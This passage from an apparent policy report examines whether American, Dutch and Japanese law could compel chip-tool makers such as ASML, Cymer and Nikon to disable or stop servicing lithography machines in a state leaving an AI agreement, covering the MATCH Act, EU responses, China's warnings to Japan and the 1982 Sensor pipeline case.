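The Entity List, the FDPR and the US-persons rule all forbid a vendor to do certain things, but none of them provides for ordering a vendor to disable a tool.

A prohibition would be enough to disable a tool that needed periodic authorization, because a renewal sent to the factory would probably count as software or servicing, which BIS could forbid. But no existing lithography tool is known to need such authorization.

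The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the most plausible source of a power to compel. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him prohibit certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and also "direct and compel" them. It applies to people and property under American jurisdiction. ASML is headquartered in the Netherlands and the tools would be in the withdrawing state, so an order to ASML itself would have a weak legal basis.

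Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML that makes the light sources for its machines, is a better target because it must obey American law. The president could argue that the act lets him direct how Cymer uses its access to a foreign customer's tool. That argument has some basis, but presidents have mainly used the act to freeze assets and ban transactions. Forcing a company to disable a customer's machine in another country would be new, and Cymer could challenge the order in court. The Defense Production Act seems less suitable because Congress wrote it mainly to make companies fill government orders before their other work.

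Even a valid order to Cymer might not disable any tools, because nobody has shown publicly that Cymer can send a command to a light source inside an installed tool. If the only connection runs through the systems of its parent company, ASML, in the Netherlands, Cymer would need ASML's help, which the Dutch government could forbid.

European governments have countermanded US orders before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. According to ChinaTalk, European governments told the companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. A subsidiary under contradictory orders from two governments has to break one country's law, and a withdrawing state would have reason to hope for such a dispute.

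Cymer is more useful to Washington as a supplier it can cut off. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and BIS could bar Cymer from supplying replacements. Each tool would then stop working when its laser wore out, unless the factory found a substitute. ChinaTalk names Japan's Gigaphoton and China's Beijing RSLaser as possible sources, so a ban on Cymer alone would not reliably stop the tools.

Washington would probably use threats to get a foreign vendor to send a disabling command. It could threaten to cut off ASML's American parts unless the company complied. The Jinhua case suggests that ASML takes American rules very seriously, but withdrawing engineers is a much smaller step than sabotaging a machine that a customer owns. The Dutch government would also have a say, and ASML could reasonably ask it for protection.

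A government that wanted to both disable the tools and end servicing would need to disable them first. If American officials ended servicing first, the factory's owner would lose its main reason to keep the tools connected and would know that disablement might follow. A broad ban on sending software to the factory could also cover a disabling update, in which case BIS would have to make an exception for it.

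### How often Washington has relented

Jinhua's employees hoped for a reprieve like the one ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, had received. Earlier in 2018, an American trade ban had crippled ZTE for three months, until it agreed to a settlement in July, according to the South China Morning Post. President Xi had asked President Trump to help. One Jinhua engineer told Bloomberg that only the two presidents could save Jinhua, and that the staff hoped their government considered them as important as ZTE.

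Jinhua received no such rescue. Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reported that a federal judge acquitted the company of economic espionage and other charges in February 2024, more than five years after the listing. The acquittal did not by itself undo the listing, which rests on an official judgement about risk. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Listings are therefore hard to reverse through the normal process, so it is less credible to promise a target that good behaviour will end its punishment.

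The October 2022 rules came with exceptions from the start, but these mostly helped foreign companies with factories in China. TSMC received a one-year waiver, according to EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*, and S&P Global reported a one-year authorization for Intel's memory plant in Dalian. YMTC received no comparable exception. In June 2026 it was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026).

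The United States has usually spared its allies' companies and kept up the pressure on the Chinese ones. ZTE is the exception, and a powerful withdrawing state would probably study that case most closely. Such a state would have far more to offer or threaten than Jinhua did, and it could negotiate with the president directly. It might also notice that the Trump administration has considered loosening chip controls and, according to ChinaTalk, has not substantively updated them since December 2024. However, the letters about Hua Hong suggest the administration is still willing to enforce controls, since it sent them shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing.

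Congress could make the restrictions harder to reverse by writing them into law, as the MATCH Act would for YMTC and other Chinese chipmakers. The president could then no longer lift them on his own. ChinaTalk expects he would still have some room to bargain over how strictly to enforce them.

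## The Dutch government, ASML's service licences and the US MATCH Act

American law does not clearly let Washington make ASML switch a machine off. ASML is Dutch, so such a power might instead come from Dutch law. The Dutch government can already stop ASML from sending customers the parts and software that keep their machines running, but it is much less clear that the government can make ASML send anything.

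### Dutch control over ASML's servicing

ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced DUV machines since 1 September 2023. EUV machines already required one because they are on the European Union's list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch rule is a ministerial regulation, so the foreign trade minister can issue or change it without a vote in parliament. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published the first version, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), two months before it took effect.

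The second version took effect much faster. Minister Klever signed a regulation on 2 September 2024 that extended the requirement to older lithography machines. The Staatscourant (2024) published it on 6 September, and it took effect the next day, five days after signature, the same interval as for the American listing of Jinhua. In January 2025 the minister extended the requirement again, and the Staatscourant (2025) published that change two days after its date. A Dutch minister can therefore restrict ASML with little legal delay.

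These rules cover servicing indirectly. Klever told MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the government controls it through the specially designed parts, software and technology that ASML exports for the machines (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2024). A repair that used only parts and knowledge already in China would presumably need no new licence.

The minister judges each application by the goods, their stated use and the customer. Klever told MPs that security is decisive and that she had not studied how individual refusals would affect Dutch or European competitiveness. The 2023 regulation also lists what appear to be grounds for withdrawing a licence that ASML already holds: the applicant gave wrong information, the holder broke the licence's conditions, or national foreign and security policy gives cause. The last ground would probably be enough for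 a minister who wanted to end servicing at a factory in a withdrawing state.

The Dutch have used licensing this way before, most importantly during Trump's first term, when they let the export licence for an EUV machine lapse. A Chinese customer was waiting for the machine, which contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. The licence lapsed after Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. This account comes from Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that uses the story to argue for private bargaining instead of legislation. The outcome is well established, though, and Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* also dates the Dutch bar on EUV sales to China to 2019.

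#### Brussels and parliament

The European Commission has no vote on individual licences. The government explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022) that issuing dual-use licences is a national power, while the member states agree the overall legal framework at EU level. Klever described the Commission's role as helping to coordinate. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 also lets a member state control goods that are not on the common list if public security requires it. The state has to notify the Commission but doesn't need its approval.

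Trade minister Sjoerdsma called that regulation the leading legal framework when he answered questions about the MATCH Act in May 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He drew three principles from it: Dutch export control treats all countries alike, the minister judges every application on its merits, and a licence requirement is not a ban. A public promise to refuse all service to any state that leaves an AI agreement would be hard to reconcile with the last two. But the Dutch have kept every EUV machine out of China under the same principles, so these probably limit what a minister can announce more than what a minister can do.

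Parliament mostly asks questions. Sjoerdsma took a month to answer the first set about the MATCH Act and answered another in June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026). MPs sometimes learn more than the public. For example, the 2022 letter came with a document they could read in confidence. A majority can force a minister out, but MPs do not approve licences, and a minister could cut off a factory before they debated it.

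### Whether a disabling command would need a licence

Export law could hinder a shutdown, because the EU regulation treats sending controlled software abroad electronically as an export, just like shipping a machine. Dutch export rules, such as one published in the Staatscourant (2024), use the same definition, and the licence application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, covers software and technology as well as goods. Whether ASML would need a licence to disable a machine therefore depends on what it would have to send.

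The analyst Richard Gordon thought ASML could send a software update that leaves the machine unable to run. The EU list covers software specially designed for the "use" of lithography tools, and the regulation defines use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair and similar work. Software written to stop a machine fits that definition badly, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the list covers it. ASML may already have a licence to send updates to the customer, but relying on a maintenance licence to shut the customer down would be legally risky.

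A short signal that triggers a function already inside the machine is less likely to need a licence, since it may contain no software or technology. If the machine needed periodic authorization, ASML could disable it without an export licence by not sending the next renewal. The minister, like BIS, might also be able to stop the machine by blocking that renewal. If ASML sent a command from an office outside the EU, Dutch export law might not apply, but the law of the country where the office is located would.

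These questions matter little if the Dutch government supports the shutdown, because the minister could grant a licence quickly. The application form allows a trial application, which lets an exporter find out in advance whether the government would approve. If the government opposes the shutdown or is undecided, the minister could leave the application unanswered, and ASML would then have a respectable legal reason not to act.

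Licensing law could not compel ASML to disable a machine, because a licence only gives permission, which the holder can leave unused. The closest the minister could come would be to attach a condition to a licence, as Dutch law allows. For example, the minister could license new software for a factory only if ASML kept a working shutdown function in its machines and agreed to use it on a written order. ASML would have reason to comply because it needs a steady supply of licences. If it broke the condition anyway, the minister could withdraw its licences, which would end servicing but leave the machines running for the time being. A court might also find that the condition exceeded the purpose of export control. No Dutch licence with such a condition is public.

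To order a shutdown directly, the government would need another law, such as the emergency powers it used on the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of the US Congress want to set by law how much servicing ASML may do for Chinese factories. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate on 13 April 2026. The bill would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American restrictions, after which the United States would apply its own to their companies.

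Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments would have to list the chipmaking equipment that China and other adversaries cannot adequately make, along with the factories to cut off from it. American diplomats would meanwhile press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to stop exporting to those factories and servicing the equipment there. After 150 days, the two departments would have to certify for each supplier country either that it has adopted matching controls, or that it has not, that diplomacy has been exhausted, and that further delay would materially undermine American national security.

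The departments could postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the defense and energy secretaries agreed. They would also have to certify that the ally was already taking concrete, verifiable steps to comply. If an ally still did not comply, the Commerce Department would require an American licence for servicing at the listed factories and normally refuse it.

The text gives an unwilling administration some leeway. It sets no deadline for issuing the final regulations and doesn't specify what happens if officials can't truthfully make either certification, perhaps because talks are still making progress. Once controls are in force, Commerce may lift them for an ally that adopts equivalent ones. If Commerce later finds that the ally has weakened its rules, it must restore the American controls within 60 days.

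The bill would apply to almost any lithography tool. It covers foreign goods with any American content, and foreign goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. It would remove the threshold that once protected the EUV machine bound for China. All immersion DUV machines count as covered equipment.

Its geographical reach is much narrower. It covers only the facilities of Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and YMTC, Chinese toolmakers, their affiliates, and other advanced factories whose owners are headquartered in a "country of concern". The Senate text takes its definition of that term from an existing legal list of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A TSMC factory in Taiwan or a Samsung factory in South Korea would not be covered even if its government left an AI agreement. To cover those states, Congress would have to write new legislation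 or BIS would have to use its existing powers.

The MATCH Act restricts servicing, but none of its provisions require ASML to disable a machine or give an official the power to order it. The Act could even obstruct a shutdown, because it defines servicing to include remote work and "updating software or firmware". Sending SMIC a disabling update could therefore require an American licence, and the official policy would be to refuse the licence.

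### How the House versions differ

Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington wrote a milder text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The committee approved the bill in April by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X. In June Baumgartner offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

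| | Senate bill, April | House committee text, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 days, if Defense and Energy agree | Up to 60 days, if State, Defense and Energy agree | Up to 60 days, without formal agreement from other departments |
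| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence | Licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The servicing row matters most for a shutdown threat. Under the House texts, officials would presume that exports to the listed factories should be refused, but the main clause on servicing only requires a licence. However, under a reporting clause, officials would certify that they review service licences "under the same standard", and it is unclear which standard that is.

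Baumgartner's texts are more explicit about how the United States would control a foreign machine. One method is to restrict which machines may contain essential American components, and officials would be asked to consider DUV light sources, optics and lasers in particular. That would make Cymer, ASML's American light-source subsidiary, central to enforcement. BIS would also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, including ASML's, setting out their obligations and the American penalties for breaking them.

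The June amendment also lets officials send Congress their certifications about allies in confidence. This would make it easier for the US and Dutch governments to disagree privately. A target might then not know whether the allies were united, which could strengthen the threat if they were divided and weaken it if they were united.

All three versions would be slow if Congress passed them only after a state had announced its departure from an AI agreement. The Senate's deadlines add up to 240 days with the waiver, and the House's to 300, before anyone writes the final regulations. Both totals fit within the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but not within the 4 months that Finke recommends. Lawmakers clearly expected the target to use the time to stockpile, because officials seeking a waiver must report on what they have done to prevent it.

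### The dispute as it stood in early December 2026

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Bloomberg's Eastland, reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the defence bill. Her unnamed sources described him as the last leader whose approval was needed. Both chambers have passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but they still had to pass this one, and the negotiators had not released the final text.

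According to Eastland, the negotiators had softened the provisions on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, but the law would not ban servicing outright. This sounds like the House's approach, though how easily BIS can grant permission will depend on the final wording.

The sponsors argue that China uses Western equipment to make chips for its military, and that American controls fail when foreign suppliers sell what American companies cannot. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, adds that they want fair competition for American toolmakers. Three House committee chairmen called for the bill on 12 November. One of them, John Moolenaar, had led an investigation into five leading toolmakers from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. It found that China's state-owned companies bought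 $26.2 billion of equipment from the five in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022, according to Amuse on X.

The sponsors are right that the existing controls left a large gap. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. SMIC uses some of them to make processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, although industry insiders estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips are usable, half the usual share. Production with such a low yield should be especially sensitive to poor maintenance.

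One argument against the bill is that it would not work for long. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up Chinese competitors. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography tools. It could hire ASML's local staff and use the data in the machines. Three American trade associations, including the chip-equipment group SEMI, asked Senate leaders in October to reconsider the export-control amendments.

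The Dutch government has objected mainly to the US setting export rules for a Dutch company. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that he shared the general security concern about uncontrolled exports of chip technology, but that every country is responsible for its own export law. He wouldn't say whether a ban on servicing would force ASML to breach its contracts, as one MP had suggested. In June he took his objections to Washington, where he met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

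Dutch officials' language became sharper as the bill advanced. *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told MPs on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He added that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

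Those preparations apparently include asking the Trump administration not to enforce the law. Amuse on X attributes that plan to Sjoerdsma, and his own remarks after a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November suggest the same. He told reporters that neither the Netherlands nor the EU wanted the act implemented, and that the administration could choose whether to do so, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The plan might work, because the Senate text gives officials the discretion described above, and the White House has reportedly asked for a narrower bill that would spare factories making older kinds of chip.

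Other European governments supported the Dutch. Germany had already objected. After the 30 November meeting, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies must be agreed and not imposed, and that he had told the US trade representative the same, as dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, warned that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress might already have voted by then, leaving mainly enforcement to negotiate.

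### How the EU could respond

Neither Šefčovič nor Forissier named a specific measure. The EU has two laws designed for roughly this kind of dispute, but neither would do much to keep ASML's engineers at work.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions, mostly concerning Cuba and Iran. A company that loses money because of these laws can sue for damages in European courts. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list, and the European Parliament and the member states would normally have two months to object.

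ASML would then be breaking European law if it obeyed the American ban and American law if it didn't. The statute allows the Commission to let a company comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests, and ASML would have a strong case because it depends on American components. After the EU added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to the statute's list in 2018, many large European companies still left Iran because they cared more about the American market.

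**The Anti-Coercion Instrument** of 2023 lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a policy on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition, since it threatens a Dutch company's trade to change Dutch export policy, although Washington would surely reply that it was protecting its own security. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate. The member states then vote by qualified majority on whether coercion has occurred, usually within eight to ten weeks, and the EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates. It could then impose tariffs, exclude American companies from public contracts or restrict exports.

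Retaliation on that scale might persuade an American president not to enforce the law, but it would come too late to save a factory that BIS had cut off overnight.

### Who could stop a shutdown

The Dutch government would struggle to prevent ASML from withdrawing service. ASML needs nobody's permission to stop repairing a machine, and the Jinhua case suggests it would stop quickly if its access to American technology were at risk. The government could protest, ask for leniency or seek European retaliation, but it would have trouble making ASML send its engineers back.

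The Dutch government's position on remote disablement is much stronger. If shutting down the machines requires an export from the Netherlands, a Dutch minister can block it by not issuing a licence. ASML would also be reluctant to stop a customer's machines against its own government's wishes, whatever the law permitted. So Washington may be able to force ASML to stop supporting a factory, but it probably needs Dutch cooperation to switch off the machines. A state planning to leave an AI agreement would have good reason to build good relations with the Dutch government first.

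China has already seen the disagreement first-hand. On 25 November, while in Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act did not pass. The Chinese government, which has called the bill "technological terrorism", can see that the EU, several member states, parts of American industry and perhaps the White House would also like to weaken it. This opposition would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of a quick, united shutdown.

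An AI agreement could still go better than this dispute suggests, because the Dutch and the EU object to controls that another government imposes on them, and the Netherlands would have signed the treaty itself. But a Dutch cabinet under commercial pressure could reconsider when it had to act on the treaty and accept the losses.

The softened version of the MATCH Act may also suit an agreement better than the original. A permanent ban on servicing punishes China whether or not it keeps its promises, so it leaves less to take away if China withdraws. If BIS can grant service licences, it could do so while China complied and stop when China gave notice of withdrawal. The threat of stopping them would work only if China believed that the licences would otherwise continue, and the officials who grant them would have to resist withdrawing them in unrelated trade disputes.

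The simplest improvement to remote disablement would be for the Netherlands to issue the export licence for a disabling command when the agreement began, so that the Dutch minister would not have to decide during a crisis. The licence would be valid from the day a state gave notice of withdrawal. A minister could still revoke it on foreign policy grounds, but would have to do so openly, and the other members would know whom to blame.

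## Japan's controls and China's warning over servicing

Even if the Netherlands licensed a shutdown of ASML's machines in advance, a withdrawing state might have working tools from Japan. Nikon and Canon make lithography tools, and other Japanese companies make equipment that any lithography tool needs to be of much use. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of such equipment. Japan has since tightened its rules on sales, but it still lets its companies service machines in Chinese factories.

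### What Japanese companies supply

Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines, the most advanced DUV tools, which print finer patterns by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, SMIC runs Nikon's NSR-S631E alongside ASML's machines on its seven-nanometre lines. Nikon probably has less than a tenth of immersion sales worldwide, but that figure is rough and doesn't show how many of its machines are in China. Canon sells older DUV machines but no immersion ones, so it matters less for AI chips.

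Every lithography tool also works alongside a coater/developer, which coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron makes most coater/developers. If they stopped working, the lithography tools beside them would have no prepared wafers to print on, regardless of who made those tools.

Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition machines give Japan less leverage because, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese versions are at or near the standard that advanced chips require. Even so, China would struggle to replace all its Tokyo Electron machines overnight. Screen, which supplies wafer-cleaning machines, and Lasertec, which supplies EUV mask testers, are less prominent, but The Japan Times (2023) described such companies as potential chokepoints.

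There is no well-known report that anyone can disable Japanese tools remotely. Bloomberg's 2024 story about a remote shutoff concerned only ASML's EUV machines. Nikon may well be able to monitor its tools remotely, but as with ASML, that would not prove it can stop them. For now, it is safer to assume that Japan could contribute only by withdrawing service.

### What Japanese law allows

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires companies to get permission from the minister of economy, trade and industry to export listed goods (Article 48) or provide listed technology (Article 25). The ministry (METI) added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the list, effective 23 July 2023. METI's summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), lists 11 items for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat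 treatment and inspection. The Taipei Times reported beforehand that the controls would cover all immersion lithography machines.

A company that exports without permission faces a fine of up to 1 billion yen, or five times the value of the goods if that is more, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. METI can also ban it from exporting for up to three years.

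METI's summary does not mention repair. The rules affect servicing indirectly, as the Dutch ones do, because they cover programs designed for using the listed machines and the technology needed to design or make them. According to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters, listed parts also need a licence when a company ships them separately for a repair, and no special procedure speeds this up. But an engineer already in China who uses unlisted parts would apparently need no licence. Hogan Lovells point out two further gaps. The act does not cover Japanese citizens who live and work abroad, whereas the American US-persons rule does cover Americans abroad, and Japan does not control the re-export of a tool from the country that first received it.

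To end servicing completely, Tokyo would therefore need a new rule or the companies' cooperation. Cooperation might not be hard to get. According to Hogan Lovells, exporters commonly consult METI unofficially when they are unsure of the rules, and a company that depends on METI for licences would probably listen if officials asked it to recall its engineers. However, Japan would find it hard to promise an informal request in a treaty.

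Remote disablement would raise the same problem in Japan as in the Netherlands. METI might be able to block a disabling update by refusing a licence, but it couldn't use its licensing power to make Nikon send the update.

Japan also changes its rules more slowly than the United States or the Netherlands, both of which have put restrictions into force within five days of signing them. METI gave two months' notice of the 2023 rules and again of its revisions in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 revision began with a draft for public comment in January and took effect on 28 May. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* translates the draft. A process of that length would use up all four months of notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement. But METI can refuse a licence for something already on the list without a new rule, so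 it could stop those exports much sooner.

The Japanese government also prefers not to single out a country. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that the 2023 controls apply regardless of destination. According to Verdict, an unnamed Japanese official told Reuters that "all you need to do is control the item" and that Japan cannot sanction specific countries unless they are directly involved in a conflict.

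Japan's licensing system already treats countries differently. Hogan Lovells reports a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and South Korea. For China, an exporter needs either a licence for each transaction or a bulk licence limited to one established customer. The act also lets the Cabinet restrict exports to fulfil a treaty, so an AI agreement that specified the penalty would probably give Japan a sound legal basis for cutting off one state.

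The United States can already restrict some Japanese servicing without Japan's help. CISTEC's *米国が著しく強化した対中輸出規制についての補足的 QA 風解説* (2022) warned Japanese companies that they could not supply American-made parts to repair their own tools in advanced Chinese factories, even where American rules did not cover the tool. At the time, American employees could not help with maintenance either.

### China's warning

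In April 2024, China's commerce ministry publicly urged Japan to reconsider its planned chip controls (TechNode, *China urges Japan to re-evaluate export controls on semiconductors*, 2024). *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reports that senior Chinese officials also privately and repeatedly threatened their Japanese counterparts with severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted sales and servicing. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the meetings.

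According to the report, Toyota privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off critical minerals the carmaker needs to build cars. Many retellings instead say that China itself threatened to withhold minerals. Toyota had reason to worry, because China temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan in 2010 after a clash in disputed waters, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. Japan has had mixed success in reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

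China's threat was well aimed because Toyota, one of Japan's most important companies, could lose the materials it needs for production if Japan restricted servicing, while Tokyo Electron would lose sales. Toyota's investment in TSMC's new chip campus in Kumamoto also gives it a role in the country's chip policy. It has no formal part in deciding on a shutdown, but a Japanese cabinet would probably consult it before agreeing to one.

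Washington responded by working with Tokyo on a plan to secure mineral supplies. American officials also kept the option of applying the foreign direct product rule to Japanese equipment, so Japan faced economic threats from both China and the United States. An AI agreement would need a similar plan for minerals in place before any member left, because a country that fears losing its car industry is a less reliable member of the coalition.

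### What Japan did next

A revision to the technical thresholds for some of the 23 items took effect on 8 September 2024, six days after the report. The government had published the change on 8 July, so it was not an act of defiance. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) explains it as a response to other countries' latest controls and an attempt to ensure a level playing field.

Japan's May 2025 revision is better evidence because the government drafted it after China's warning. It covered chip-testing equipment, photomasks, annealing machines and tools that reduce errors on lithography machines, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025). China's commerce ministry said it strongly opposed the controls and would take "necessary measures".

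Japan has tightened its export controls twice more since then, in October 2025 and February 2026. Hamamoto (2026), who writes for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, found no new amendment as of 6 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk, servicing remains legal even on machines that Japanese companies can no longer sell to China.

Japan thus restricted sales despite China's anger but did not ban servicing. China's warning may have helped prevent a ban, but Japan had good reasons to allow servicing even without a threat. The Dutch still allow it too, and ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

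Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. In response, China stopped importing Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. These measures were a reaction to remarks about Taiwan, so they are weak evidence of how China would react to a servicing ban. They do make Toyota's fear more plausible, because China's list of dual-use goods includes minerals.

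The MATCH Act would force Japan, as well as the Netherlands, to take a position on servicing. The Dutch have openly opposed the bill, and Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists Belgium, Portugal and Sweden among their supporters. Japan appears to have made no comparable public protest.

Japan is unlikely to be silent out of indifference. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that it accounts for an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's. Japan may be lobbying privately, or it may prefer to let Washington take the blame. ChinaTalk argues that an act of Congress would let the president tell China he had no choice. A Japanese prime minister could use the same excuse, which might make Japan more willing to comply with an American ban than to announce its own.

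### If ASML's machines stop and Nikon's keep running

Suppose the Netherlands agrees to a shutdown, Japan refuses, and ASML can disable its DUV machines in China. Hindustan Times reports an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, and IO+ puts the number made by ASML at more than 300. If both figures count the same kinds of machine, about 40, or 12 percent, came from other makers, presumably mostly Nikon. Both figures are minimums from different sources, so the real share could easily be 5 percent, or 17 machines. A factory that bought only from ASML would stop completely, while one that bought half its machines from Nikon might keep half its capacity.

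A government attempting a breakout would use the surviving machines to make AI chips first and let production of chips for phones and cars collapse. How much AI chip production survived would therefore depend on the share of the country's capacity that AI chips had used before. The table assumes that 12 percent of the machines survive and that all of them can make AI chips.

| Capacity that AI chips used before the shutdown | AI chip output that survives if Nikon's machines work as well as ASML's | If they are half as productive |
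|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | All of it | 59 percent |
| 25 percent | 47 percent | 24 percent |
| 50 percent | 24 percent | 12 percent |

Even a small number of Nikon machines could therefore preserve much of a modest AI chip programme, although not immediately. Each pattern that SMIC prints on a wafer must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Its engineers adjust each process to particular machines, so moving a process from ASML machines to Nikon machines could take months. The Nikon machines are also probably spread across factories with different owners, and some of those factories make memory chips. AI chip production might fall close to zero and then partly recover, which would still give the other members time to negotiate.

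Japan's refusal would matter less if Taiwan or South Korea left an agreement, because Nikon doesn't make the EUV machines that their most advanced factories use.

If withdrawing service were the coalition's only option, Japan's refusal would do more damage than one would expect from the 12 percent. Tokyo Electron would keep the coater/developers running, and Japan's Gigaphoton could continue supplying lasers for DUV machines, including some of ASML's. ASML's machines would still lack other parts and specialist help, but they would probably last longer. An agreement that relies on withdrawing service from Chinese factories therefore needs Japan's commitment as well as the Netherlands'.

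## What a vendor risks when it cuts off a customer

Governments can order or permit a shutdown, but the customer would sue the vendor. In 1982 a Dutch court ordered a company in the Netherlands to fulfill a contract despite a US prohibition. If the United States told ASML to cut off a customer and the Dutch government disagreed, the customer's lawyers would probably cite that case first.

### Sensor and the Soviet gas pipeline

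After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which threatened to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983) points out that some of these licensees had no other connection with the United States, and that most had signed their licences long before.

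Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with an American parent. Earlier that year a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles (CEP), had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors for oil and gas surveys, from Sensor. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the delivery terms named the Soviet Union. After several weeks Sensor told CEP that it could not deliver because, as a subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to respect the embargo. CEP asked the District Court in The Hague to order delivery.

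Sensor pleaded force majeure, which excuses a party from a contract when something outside its control prevents it from performing. On 17 September 1982 the court, applying Dutch law, rejected the plea after considering whether international law gave the United States any authority over the sale. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the possible grounds. A state may regulate its own nationals, but the court considered Sensor Dutch because it was incorporated and based in the Netherlands. A state may also defend its security against acts abroad, but the court did not think this foreign policy aim qualified. The court also found that a sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union did not have the kind of direct effect inside the United States that might have justified the ban. It ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty.

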